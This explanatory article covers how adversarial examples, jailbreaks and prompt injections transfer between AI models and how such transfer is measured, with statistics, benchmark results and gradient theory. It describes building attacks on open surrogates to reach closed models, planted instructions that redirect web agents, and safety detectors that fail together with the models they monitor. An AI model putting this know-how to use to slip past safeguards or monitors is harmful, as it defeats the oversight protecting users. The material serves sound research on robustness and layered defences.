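# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks between AI models as a measure of shared vulnerability

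## What it means for an attack to transfer

In machine learning, an attack is an input that someone designs to make a model fail, such as a photograph with its pixels adjusted until an image classifier names the wrong object, or a prompt worded so that a chatbot gives help its developers trained it to refuse. An attack transfers when it also works on a second model that its author didn't design it for. Attackers value transfer because it lets them reach systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Transfer also matters to anyone who runs several models side by side, because an input that defeats two models suggests that they share a weakness and would fail together.

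### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Most of the early experiments used MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. The classifier's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using a loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. An algorithm computes how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, shifts all the weights to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

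Training computes how the loss depends on the weights, then changes the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same computation to raise the loss by changing the picture while the weights stay fixed. The result of the computation is then the input gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Together, these rates give the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest.

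An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with an image x that the classifier labels correctly and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel within the permitted range of brightness. This problem generally can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimizer that balances the size of the change against the loss for l. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the optimizer found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image.

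Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up where the input gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

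x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. A step of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph. The standard illustration uses a picture of a panda. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) prints a version in which the network labels the original correctly but labels the altered copy a wombat, though a human viewer sees no difference between them.

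### Refusal, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train it on huge amounts of internet text, much of it objectionable, and the model at this stage will continue almost any text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. This second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

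A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that it learned to refuse in safety training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but that safety training never covered. Programs can also search for jailbreaks, much as they search for adversarial images, but the search is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A jailbreak also doesn't have to be a small change to an existing input. It succeeds if the answer contains the forbidden help, and because someone has to judge whether it does, success is less clear-cut than when a model mislabels a digit.

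Prompt injection has a different victim, the user of an AI agent, which is a language model that reads web pages, e-mails or files and takes actions for its user. A third party can plant instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them against the user's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types, and attributes it to the fact that these systems receive data and instructions through the same channel.

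### Practising on one model to attack another

An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute input gradients directly. Black-box access only lets the attacker send inputs and see the outputs, which may be only a label. Companies that keep their models on their own servers offer the public black-box access, while developers who publish a model's weights give everyone white-box access.

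A black-box attacker can estimate the missing gradient by sending many slightly different queries, but queries cost money and a run of odd ones may attract notice. To avoid this, the attacker can take a model whose weights are available, called the source model or surrogate, build the attack on their own machine with white-box tools, and send only the finished input to the target model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats the strictest case, in which the attacker cannot query the target at all and trains a surrogate on separately collected data. For language models, NIST concludes that attackers can use open-weight models to develop attacks on closed ones.

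A "black-box" attacker can know more about the target than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that an attacker who knows what a classifier is for also knows roughly what data it learned from. For example, a classifier that tells animals apart has learned from pictures of animals. A surrogate for it will have learned from similar pictures, so the source and target in a transfer experiment usually have much in common before the attack begins.

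### Early history

Biggio and Roli trace the history to 2004, before deep learning, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam e-mail could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) describes the use of a surrogate, or stand-in, to attack detectors of malware hidden in PDF files. The attacker knows what kind of detector is in use but has neither its weights nor its training data, so they gather similar files, train a surrogate detector and attack that.

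Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between image networks in the same year. It surprised them, because one would expect the exact change that fools a network to depend on accidents of its training. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. Examples built against one network fooled a network of the same design, trained on the other half, 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the adversarial changes by about 40% on average, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise. The two networks were therefore sensitive to some of the same directions of change, even though they shared no training images.

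Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation based on linear models. A purely linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε · m · n, so changes too small to see can have a large effect when there are many pixels. Neural networks, they argued, behave much like linear models over short distances, and networks that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a direction that harms one will tend to harm another. This would also explain why models fooled by the same example often give the same wrong answer, which chance does not explain well. They built examples against a deep network and tested them on two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and the classifier both erred, a nearly linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label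 84.6% of the time, and a strongly non-linear one did so 54.3% of the time.

They did not claim that this explained every transferred mistake, and later work weakened the premise. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its adversarial copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The observed agreement between models does not depend on whether this explanation is right.

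Transfer became a practical method of attack in 2016. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for customers online. They could see only the label it returned for each image. They started with 150 digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then generated new images where the substitute's output was changing fastest and repeated the process. The final substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on it. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) did the same to models hosted by Amazon and Google with 800 queries each, and reported error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

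These figures did much to establish transfer as a security problem, but they came from favourable conditions. The researchers had ordered the target models through their own accounts, and the MetaMind model had learned from a public set of small grey images of digits. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the early evidence of transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm came only from toy data sets. The substitute had also learned from the target's answers, so it was a rough copy by design. Its success is therefore much better evidence of how exposed a model is to people who can query it than of what two independently built models have in common.

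*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that jailbreaks optimized on open language models also worked on closed chatbots, though success rates varied widely.

### Transfer as evidence that models fail together

Suppose a car reads road signs with two neural networks, the second as a backup, and stops if either one detects a stop sign. If each network misses one stop sign in a hundred, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same sign once in ten thousand. Now suppose someone alters a stop sign so that the first network classifies it as a yield sign, and the second network, given the same image, does too. The backup makes the car a hundred times less likely to miss a stop sign when the networks' misses are unrelated, but it doesn't help with this sign, and the car fails to stop.

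The first half of that story has happened in the laboratory, where Papernot, Jha and colleagues produced an image of a stop sign that looks ordinary to a person but that a particular network classifies as a yield sign. A transfer experiment measures whether a second network would make the same mistake. If 65% of the attacks that fool the first network also fool the second, the backup stops the other 35%, and an attacker who can make many altered signs will look for one that fools both.

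Some early papers tested this kind of redundancy directly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in the random choices made during training, and pooled their outputs. Examples aimed at all twelve networks produced an error rate of 91.1%. Examples aimed at just one still produced 87.9%, so the other eleven added almost no protection. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested five classifiers of different types that decided by vote, and the vote was wrong on up to 44.14% of the examples transferred from one of those types. Variety seems to have helped, but the two experiments used different source models, so this is not a controlled comparison.

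Developers of language models also rely on redundancy. They often add a second model that reads the first model's prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. NIST warns that such detectors "may have correlated failures" with the models they monitor. If a jailbreak that works on the main model also gets past the detector, the second layer adds little protection.

Transfer is an easy kind of evidence to collect for this sort of correlation, since it only requires building attacks on one model, trying them on another, and counting how many succeed. The count can mislead, however, when the second model makes many errors even without an attack. One of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested was deliberately crude, and it misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples they had built against a much better network. It also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its errors on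 the adversarial examples are not evidence of transfer.

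## How transfer is measured and what it must be compared with

### The transfer rate and its direction

Suppose a researcher sends the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts to two language models and counts a failure whenever a model gives the forbidden help. Model A fails on 200 prompts, model B fails on 300, and both fail on 150.

| | B fails | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 150 | 50 | 200 |
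| A refuses | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The transfer rate from A to B is the probability that B fails on a prompt given that A fails on it, or P(B fails | A fails). Suppose both models face the same attack prompts, and A fails on 200, B fails on 300, and both fail on 150. The transfer rate is then 150/200, or 75%, from A to B and 150/300, or 50%, from B to A. Because both rates have the same numerator, the ratio between them always equals the ratio of the models' failure rates (75/50 = 300/200). When two models face the same attacks, the transfer rate is therefore always higher from the more robust model to the less robust one.

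In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in prompt injection. They tested agents built on six language models on copies of popular websites, using the same 630 combinations of task and planted text for each model. An injection counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted link or button. 13% of the injections worked on GPT-5 and 43% worked on DeepSeek-R1. Of those that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1. It follows that about 27% (88.8% × 13/43) of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5.

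Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that succeed against the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that succeed against weaker ones. The 88.8% transfer rate to DeepSeek-R1 supports this, since it is about twice that model's overall failure rate of 43%. The difference in transfer rates between the two directions is not further evidence, because any two models that fail on 13% and 43% of the same attacks will show it, even if their failures are unrelated.

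### Correcting for the base rate

A transfer rate of 75% can only be interpreted by comparing it with how often B fails anyway. In the example, B fails on 30% of all prompts and on only 19% of those that A refuses (150 of 800). If the two models failed independently, they would both fail on about 60 prompts (0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000). They actually both fail on 150, so their failures are clearly related.

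If we replace B with a model C that fails on a random 80% of all prompts, about 160 of the 200 prompts that beat A will also beat C, a transfer rate of 80%. That is higher than the rate from A to B, but 160 joint failures is exactly what we would expect if A and C failed independently. Knowing that a prompt beat A therefore doesn't help predict whether it will beat C.

Two standard statistics correct for this. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It takes the difference between the actual and the expected share of joint failures and divides it by a term that depends on the two failure rates:

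φ = (0.15 − 0.2 × 0.3) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.183 ≈ 0.49

Cohen's kappa starts from agreement of both kinds. A and B agree on 800 of the 1,000 prompts, the 150 that beat both and the 650 that beat neither. Independence predicts agreement on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. Kappa is the actual excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 0.47

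For A and C both statistics are zero. Applied to right and wrong answers on ordinary questions, kappa is a measure of error consistency.

Anyone who stacks two safeguards can use phi to calculate the chance that an input gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give this chance as exactly p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the input getting past each safeguard alone. They also note that phi cannot reach 1 unless the two failure rates are equal. If every prompt that beat A also beat B, transfer from A to B would be 100%, but phi would be only 0.76. A phi of 0.49 is therefore closer to its maximum than it looks, and phi values for pairs with different failure rates are not directly comparable. Phi also becomes unstable when failures are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on a well-defended model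 that complied with about 15 of 100 requests, and the correlations between pairs of runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

Published figures don't all use the conditional definition. Suppose someone had built all 1,000 prompts on A, making A the source. *JailBound* (2026) defines the transfer success rate as the target's failure rate on every attack optimized on the source, including attacks that didn't work there, which gives 30%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, divides the target's failure rate by the source's, which gives 1.5. The transfer matrix in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) counts only attacks that succeeded on the source, which gives 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a symmetric measure, the chance that both models fail given that at least one does, which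 gives 150 out of 350, or 43%. Readers can't tell from one of these numbers how alike the two models are unless they know its definition.

### Strong attacks, fragile targets and related pairs

A high transfer rate can have three causes. The attacks may be strong enough to work on most models, or the target may be vulnerable to most attacks. The third cause, and the only one specific to the pair, is that the source and target may have something in common that other pairs lack.

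With several sources and several targets, it is possible to separate them. Let P be the chance that an attack built on source s succeeds on target t. Its odds are P/(1 − P), so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds can be written as a sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = strength of s's attacks + fragility of t + pair term for s and t

The pair terms have to average zero across each row and each column of the table, since otherwise one could shift any amount between them and the other two terms. Suppose the success rates are these:

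| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on source 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Attacks built on source 2 | 50% | 20% |

The odds of success are 4 to 1 for source 1 against X, 1 to 1 for source 1 against Y and for source 2 against X, and 1 to 4 for source 2 against Y. Moving from Y to X multiplies the odds by four for either source, and moving from source 2 to source 1 multiplies them by four for either target. In natural logarithms, the attack strengths of sources 1 and 2 are +0.693 and −0.693, and the fragilities of X and Y are also +0.693 and −0.693. These numbers reproduce all four cells (for source 1 against X, 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, the log-odds of 80%), so the pair terms are exactly zero. Strong attacks and a fragile target fully explain the 80%, so that figure alone doesn't show that source 1 and X share a weakness. If that cell were 95% and the other three were unchanged, its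 odds would be 19 to 1 instead of the 4 to 1 predicted from the other three, and the excess would appear as a pair term.

The calculation uses log-odds because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes a success rate less when the rate is near 0% or 100%. A fourfold increase in the odds raises a success rate from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points, but raises 80% only to 94%. Someone subtracting percentages could mistake the difference between these gains for a special relation between two models.

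Psychologists have long used a similar model for exams, the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this family of models to safety tests, with language models as the students and prompts as the questions. Because safety prompts differ a good deal in how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones, it adds a number for each prompt that describes this sharpness. Neither version has a pair term.

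In an experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, attack success rates depended almost entirely on the target. They protected one language model, Vicuna-7B, with seven different safeguards, one at a time. They then built a set of attacks against each protected version and against the unprotected model, and tried every set on every version. Most sets worked nearly as well on the other versions as on the one they were built for, which would normally count as strong transfer. But the version being attacked accounted for 97.7% of the variance in success rates, and the version the attacks were built against accounted for only 0.7%. One very effective safeguard produced much of that difference, though without it the figures were still 66.7% and 8.5%. Four of the seven safeguards almost never changed the model's reply to an attack, so "transfer" between them mostly meant attacking the same unprotected model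 again.

A pair term is defined only relative to the other pairs in the table. If every model in the table has the same flaw, all the attacks look strong and all the targets look fragile, but the pair terms stay at zero.

### Which attacks enter the set

The base rate has to come from comparable attacks, because it can vary greatly with the attacks chosen. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed prompt injections from a public contest on models released after the contest ended. GPT-5, set to reason at length, failed on 22% of them, though it had failed on at most 0.2% of the attacks in standard agent benchmarks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed on 32%, compared with under 5% on one such benchmark. A transfer rate of 25% to GPT-5 would be far above the benchmark rate but only slightly above the contest rate. The best comparison is with attacks of the same kind, made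 with the same effort, but not selected for success against the source model.

Prompts that are not really attacks cause a different problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published jailbreak study. The models in that study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Many were harmless questions, and only one of the ten in the political activities category would clearly have broken the policy it was meant to test.

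If 200 questions like these were added to the example above and both models answered them all, A would "fail" on 400 of 1,200 prompts, B on 500 and both on 350. Transfer from A to B would rise from 75% to 87.5%, and phi from 0.49 to 0.66. Correcting for the base rate doesn't prevent this, because the models really do agree on the added prompts, even though those prompts aren't dangerous.

How people find attacks can also affect measured transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition in which entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. The organizers say this may inflate transfer. Researchers who keep only the attacks that succeed against the source model cannot compute phi or kappa from their data, because they have dropped the bottom row of the two-by-two table, which contains the prompts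 the source refused.

### One response or several

An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it sees the same picture. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on the next try. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

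Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the second had one. They also tested the effect of extra attempts directly, by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, half of the requests produced at least one response that a graded judge counted as harmful help.

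A transfer experiment can make even identical models appear to share few vulnerabilities if each prompt is tried more times on one model than on the other. Suppose an attacker has two identical copies of a model and a set of prompts that each succeed on 5% of responses. If the attacker tries each prompt 50 times on the first copy, 92% of the prompts will succeed at least once. If the attacker then tries each of those successful prompts once on the second copy, the measured transfer rate will be only 5%.

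Rerunning the attacks on their own source would reveal the mistake, because they would succeed only 5% of the time there too. A transfer rate should therefore be reported alongside the source's rerun rate. If attacks succeed 40% of the time on the target and 50% of the time when rerun on their source, most of the apparent failure to transfer comes from luck in the original selection.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They used half of a model's responses to find the prompts that worked best on it and the other half to measure how well those prompts worked, so that lucky successes in the first half would not inflate the measurement. On those prompts, a near-copy that shared the model's pretraining (the first stage of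 its training) failed 99.4% as often as the model itself, and a model pretrained separately on the same data failed 93.1% as often.

Chang and colleagues also corrected the correlations between models for the noise from having only 20 responses. They estimated how well each model's results would agree with those from a repeat of the same test, then divided the raw correlation by the geometric mean of the two estimates. After this correction, the near-copies correlated at 0.984. But when they counted a prompt as successful only if it worked at least nine times in ten, just 75.0% of one model's successful prompts also succeeded on its near-copy. Part of the loss must come from prompts close to the cut-off, which can land on either side of it by chance, so yes-or-no scoring can make very similar models look noticeably different.

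Researchers still commonly sample only one response per prompt. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sampled ten. They used the average score to rate a jailbreak's strength on the source model and the highest score to decide whether it had worked on the target model.

### Who judges success

The cheapest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as a success. A model can avoid those phrases and still give no help, for instance by rambling or by misunderstanding the request. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, uses a language model to grade the reply instead. The grader notes whether the reply is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.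 The score is then

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply that refuses scores zero, and so does one that complies with nothing of use.

Souly and colleagues paid people to rate 1,361 replies on the same scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored the replies 0.484 higher than they did, and StrongREJECT 0.012 higher. The rank correlation with the human ranking of 17 jailbreak methods was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and −0.39 for phrase matching, which means that phrase matching tended to reverse the order.

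An inaccurate judge can make attacks appear to transfer when they don't. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a judge following the StrongREJECT criteria counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Under phrase matching, the attacks succeeded on 46 of 50 requests on Llama 2 and on all 50 on Vicuna, so transfer from Llama 2 to Vicuna was 100%, but this reflected a harmless habit of translating that the two models shared. The StrongREJECT judge found one success on Llama 2 and three on Vicuna, too few to measure transfer.

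Judges can also miss successful attacks. In the same study, a fine-tuned classifier detected no successes for an attack that wraps requests in fiction, while the graded judge put the success rate at 37.3%. The choice of grading model only partly explains such gaps. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that six ways of judging differed substantially in their agreement with people, even though nearly all used the same underlying model.

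A judge that is equally accurate on two targets can still distort the comparison between them if its mix of errors differs. The measured success rate equals the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge's mistakes on the second are mostly false alarms. In a transfer matrix, the second system would look more vulnerable than it is.

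It is good practice to check the judge's labels against human labels for each target model. After auditing their judge, Chang and colleagues revised the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Their comparison between related and unrelated models still held, because their own labels on a sample of replies showed the same pattern.

### What counts as independent

Phi and kappa compare two models with a hypothetical pair that fail independently at the same overall rates. This baseline, called a null model, assumes that every prompt is equally likely to succeed against a given model, which is false for jailbreaks.

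The counts in the original table could also arise if 200 of the 1,000 prompts were strong attacks, 800 were weak, and the models failed independently within each group. Suppose A fails on 80% of the strong prompts and 5% of the weak ones, which is 160 + 40 = 200 failures, and B fails on 90% of the strong prompts and 15% of the weak ones, which is 180 + 120 = 300. They would then fail together on 0.8 × 0.9 × 200 = 144 strong prompts and 0.05 × 0.15 × 800 = 6 weak ones, which gives the same 150 joint failures as in the table. The phi of 0.49 is still correct, but the mix of strong and weak prompts is enough to produce it, since phi is zero within each group.

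Whether to subtract prompt strength depends on the purpose. If B is a backup for A, all 150 joint failures matter, whatever their cause. Someone who wants to know whether A and B share a special flaw should subtract the joint failures expected of any two models. But a prompt may be strong because most models have the same flaw, in which case subtracting its strength also removes that shared weakness from the measurement.

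*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) works through this problem for language models answering exam questions. Earlier studies had found that models agree more than their accuracies predict, especially in their mistakes. Jo and colleagues re-examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, covering 72 and 451 models. As a baseline, they estimated how likely each model was to answer each question correctly. They then subtracted that estimate from the actual result and correlated the remainders between models. Nearly all models looked strongly correlated when the baseline ignored question difficulty, but once it allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply and some became slightly negative.

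They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model explains all the agreement and leaves the AI models independent. An extreme example assigns each question a hidden type that determines which AI models will get it wrong. It fits perfectly, but we learn nothing from it, so the analyst has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to count as expected.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is calculated. Suppose that when two models both get a four-option question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers spread evenly over the three options, chance agreement is 33% and kappa is 0.40. If one tempting option draws 70% of the wrong answers and the others draw 15% each, chance agreement is 53.5% and kappa falls to 0.14. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares two published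 measures that differ in this way, and the one that assumes an even spread gives higher kappas.

Experiments on attacks show that adjusting for difficulty can make a measured effect smaller or larger. Among six of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, excluding the one that blocked nearly everything, the average phi between pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily each harmful request succeeded on the unprotected model. They also compared the pairs with a stricter baseline than zero, the correlation of 0.62 between two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. No pair clearly exceeded it. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each jailbreak template and of each harmful request, the gap in correlation between near-copies and models with separate pretraining grew from 0.210 to 0.525, because the subtraction removed what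 all the models had in common and left what was particular to each pretraining run.

The choice of models matters as much as the null model, because difficulty is estimated from the models in the study. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The agreement among OpenAI's models became visible as they added models from other developers, some of which got those questions right. Similarly, 40 random forests, a type of classifier, trained to predict people's incomes looked independent until the analysis included other types of classifier. Similarity among models is therefore hard to detect when a study includes only very similar ones. In a jailbreak study of a single model family, it would be similarly hard to tell a strong attack from a weakness of that family.

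Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify their null model and their choice of models and items, repeat the analysis under every reasonable null model, and look for an explanation when the results disagree. They found an explanation in the larger collection, where the models fell into two clusters that tended to match their developers but not strengths in particular subjects. From this they concluded that some of the excess agreement was real. In the smaller collection, the models differed only in overall ability, and the data were not enough to tell whether they were independent or all alike.

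## Theory: aligned gradients

A pair term above zero means that attacks transfer between two particular models more often than expected from the strength of the attacks and the fragility of the target. Demontis and colleagues derived a possible cause of this excess, the angle between the two models' input gradients. They treat the loss as linear near the original input, which makes the effect of a transferred attack easy to calculate.

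### From the source's gradient to the target's loss

Let s be the source model's input gradient at some image and t the target model's input gradient at the same image. If an attacker changes the image by a small amount δ, the target's loss rises by roughly

δ · t

The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, so each pixel contributes its change times the rate at which the loss responds to that pixel.

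The attacker doesn't know t. They can only choose the δ that raises the source's loss most, subject to a limit ε on the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). For a fixed length, δ · s is largest when δ points in the same direction as s, so the best choice is

δ = ε · s / ‖s‖

where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Inserting this into the first expression gives the rise in the target's loss:

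ε · (s · t) / ‖s‖ = ε · ‖t‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and the equality holds because s · t = ‖s‖ · ‖t‖ · cos θ. The length of the source's gradient cancels out.

An attacker with white-box access to the target would follow t itself, so cos θ would be 1 and the rise would be ε · ‖t‖. Dividing the transferred rise by this white-box rise gives cos θ, the gradient alignment, which is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

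Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6, while a white-box attack of the same size raises it by 2.0. If the cosine were zero, the transferred attack would leave the loss unchanged, and if it were negative, the attack would make the target more confident in the correct label.

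An attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to change the label. If that takes a rise of 1.0, the white-box attack in the example succeeds and the transferred one fails. But doubling ε raises the target's loss by 1.2, so the transferred attack then succeeds. In general, a transferred attack has to be 1/cos θ times as large as the smallest successful white-box attack, or about 3.3 times in this case. The same two models can therefore show little transfer under a tight limit on the perturbation and a lot under a loose one.

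Many image attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. The attacker's best option is then the fast gradient sign method, applied to s. It raises the target's loss by ε · Σ sign(sᵢ) · tᵢ, compared with ε · Σ |tᵢ| for a white-box attack. The ratio of the two is the sum of |tᵢ| over pixels where the gradients agree in sign, minus the sum where they disagree, divided by the total. For example, with three pixels, t = (3, −2, 1) and source signs (+, −, −), the loss rises by (3 + 2 − 1)ε = 4ε, which is two thirds of the 6ε that a white-box attack would achieve.

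### What describes the source, the target and the pair

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer:

- **The size of the target's gradient**, ‖t‖, describes only the target. A target with a large gradient is easier to damage from any source that is at all aligned with it.
- **Gradient alignment**, cos θ, describes the pair.
- **The variability of the source's loss surface** describes only the source. It is the variance of the source's loss at the attack point when one retrains the source on fresh samples of the same kind of data. An attack climbs towards a peak in the source's loss, and if that peak moves with every new sample, the target probably doesn't have it.

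These correspond roughly to the target fragility, pair term and attack strength of a transfer table. Only alignment is evidence that two models share something. The correspondence isn't exact, because a source equally well aligned with every target will appear to produce strong attacks, and its pair terms will be zero. The derivation doesn't explain why separately trained models should have aligned gradients. One proposal is that they learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

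The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks often transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) attributes this asymmetry, in networks of the same design, to differences in gradient length. If the source in the example above has a gradient of length 1, an attack from the target back to the source raises the source's loss by 0.15, compared with 0.6 for the target in the original direction, although the cosine is 0.3 both ways.

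### Why small cosines matter in high dimension

A cosine of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, is far larger than chance would produce between two directions in the space of images. That space has one dimension for each number in an image, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always much closer to a right angle. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the cosine between random directions in n dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a typical random cosine is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 is 39 times larger, and by their bound the probability of a random pair reaching it is below one in 10³²⁶.

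Suppose a white-box attack has to change each pixel by half a brightness level out of 255. If the loss keeps rising linearly, an attack with a cosine of 0.1 needs changes of five levels, which are still hard to see. A typical random direction would need changes of about 194 levels, which would destroy the picture.

However, real gradients are not random directions, so chance agreement between them can be more likely. If the gradients of all image networks lay in the same thousand-dimensional subspace, a typical chance cosine would be about 0.03. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between the source model's gradient at one image and the target model's gradient at a different image.

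In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the gradients almost orthogonal (at right angles). Yet most attacks aimed at any wrong label transferred when they changed the images by about 23 brightness levels on average. The target models classified only 5% to 39% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 67% to 86% of images with random noise of about the same strength.

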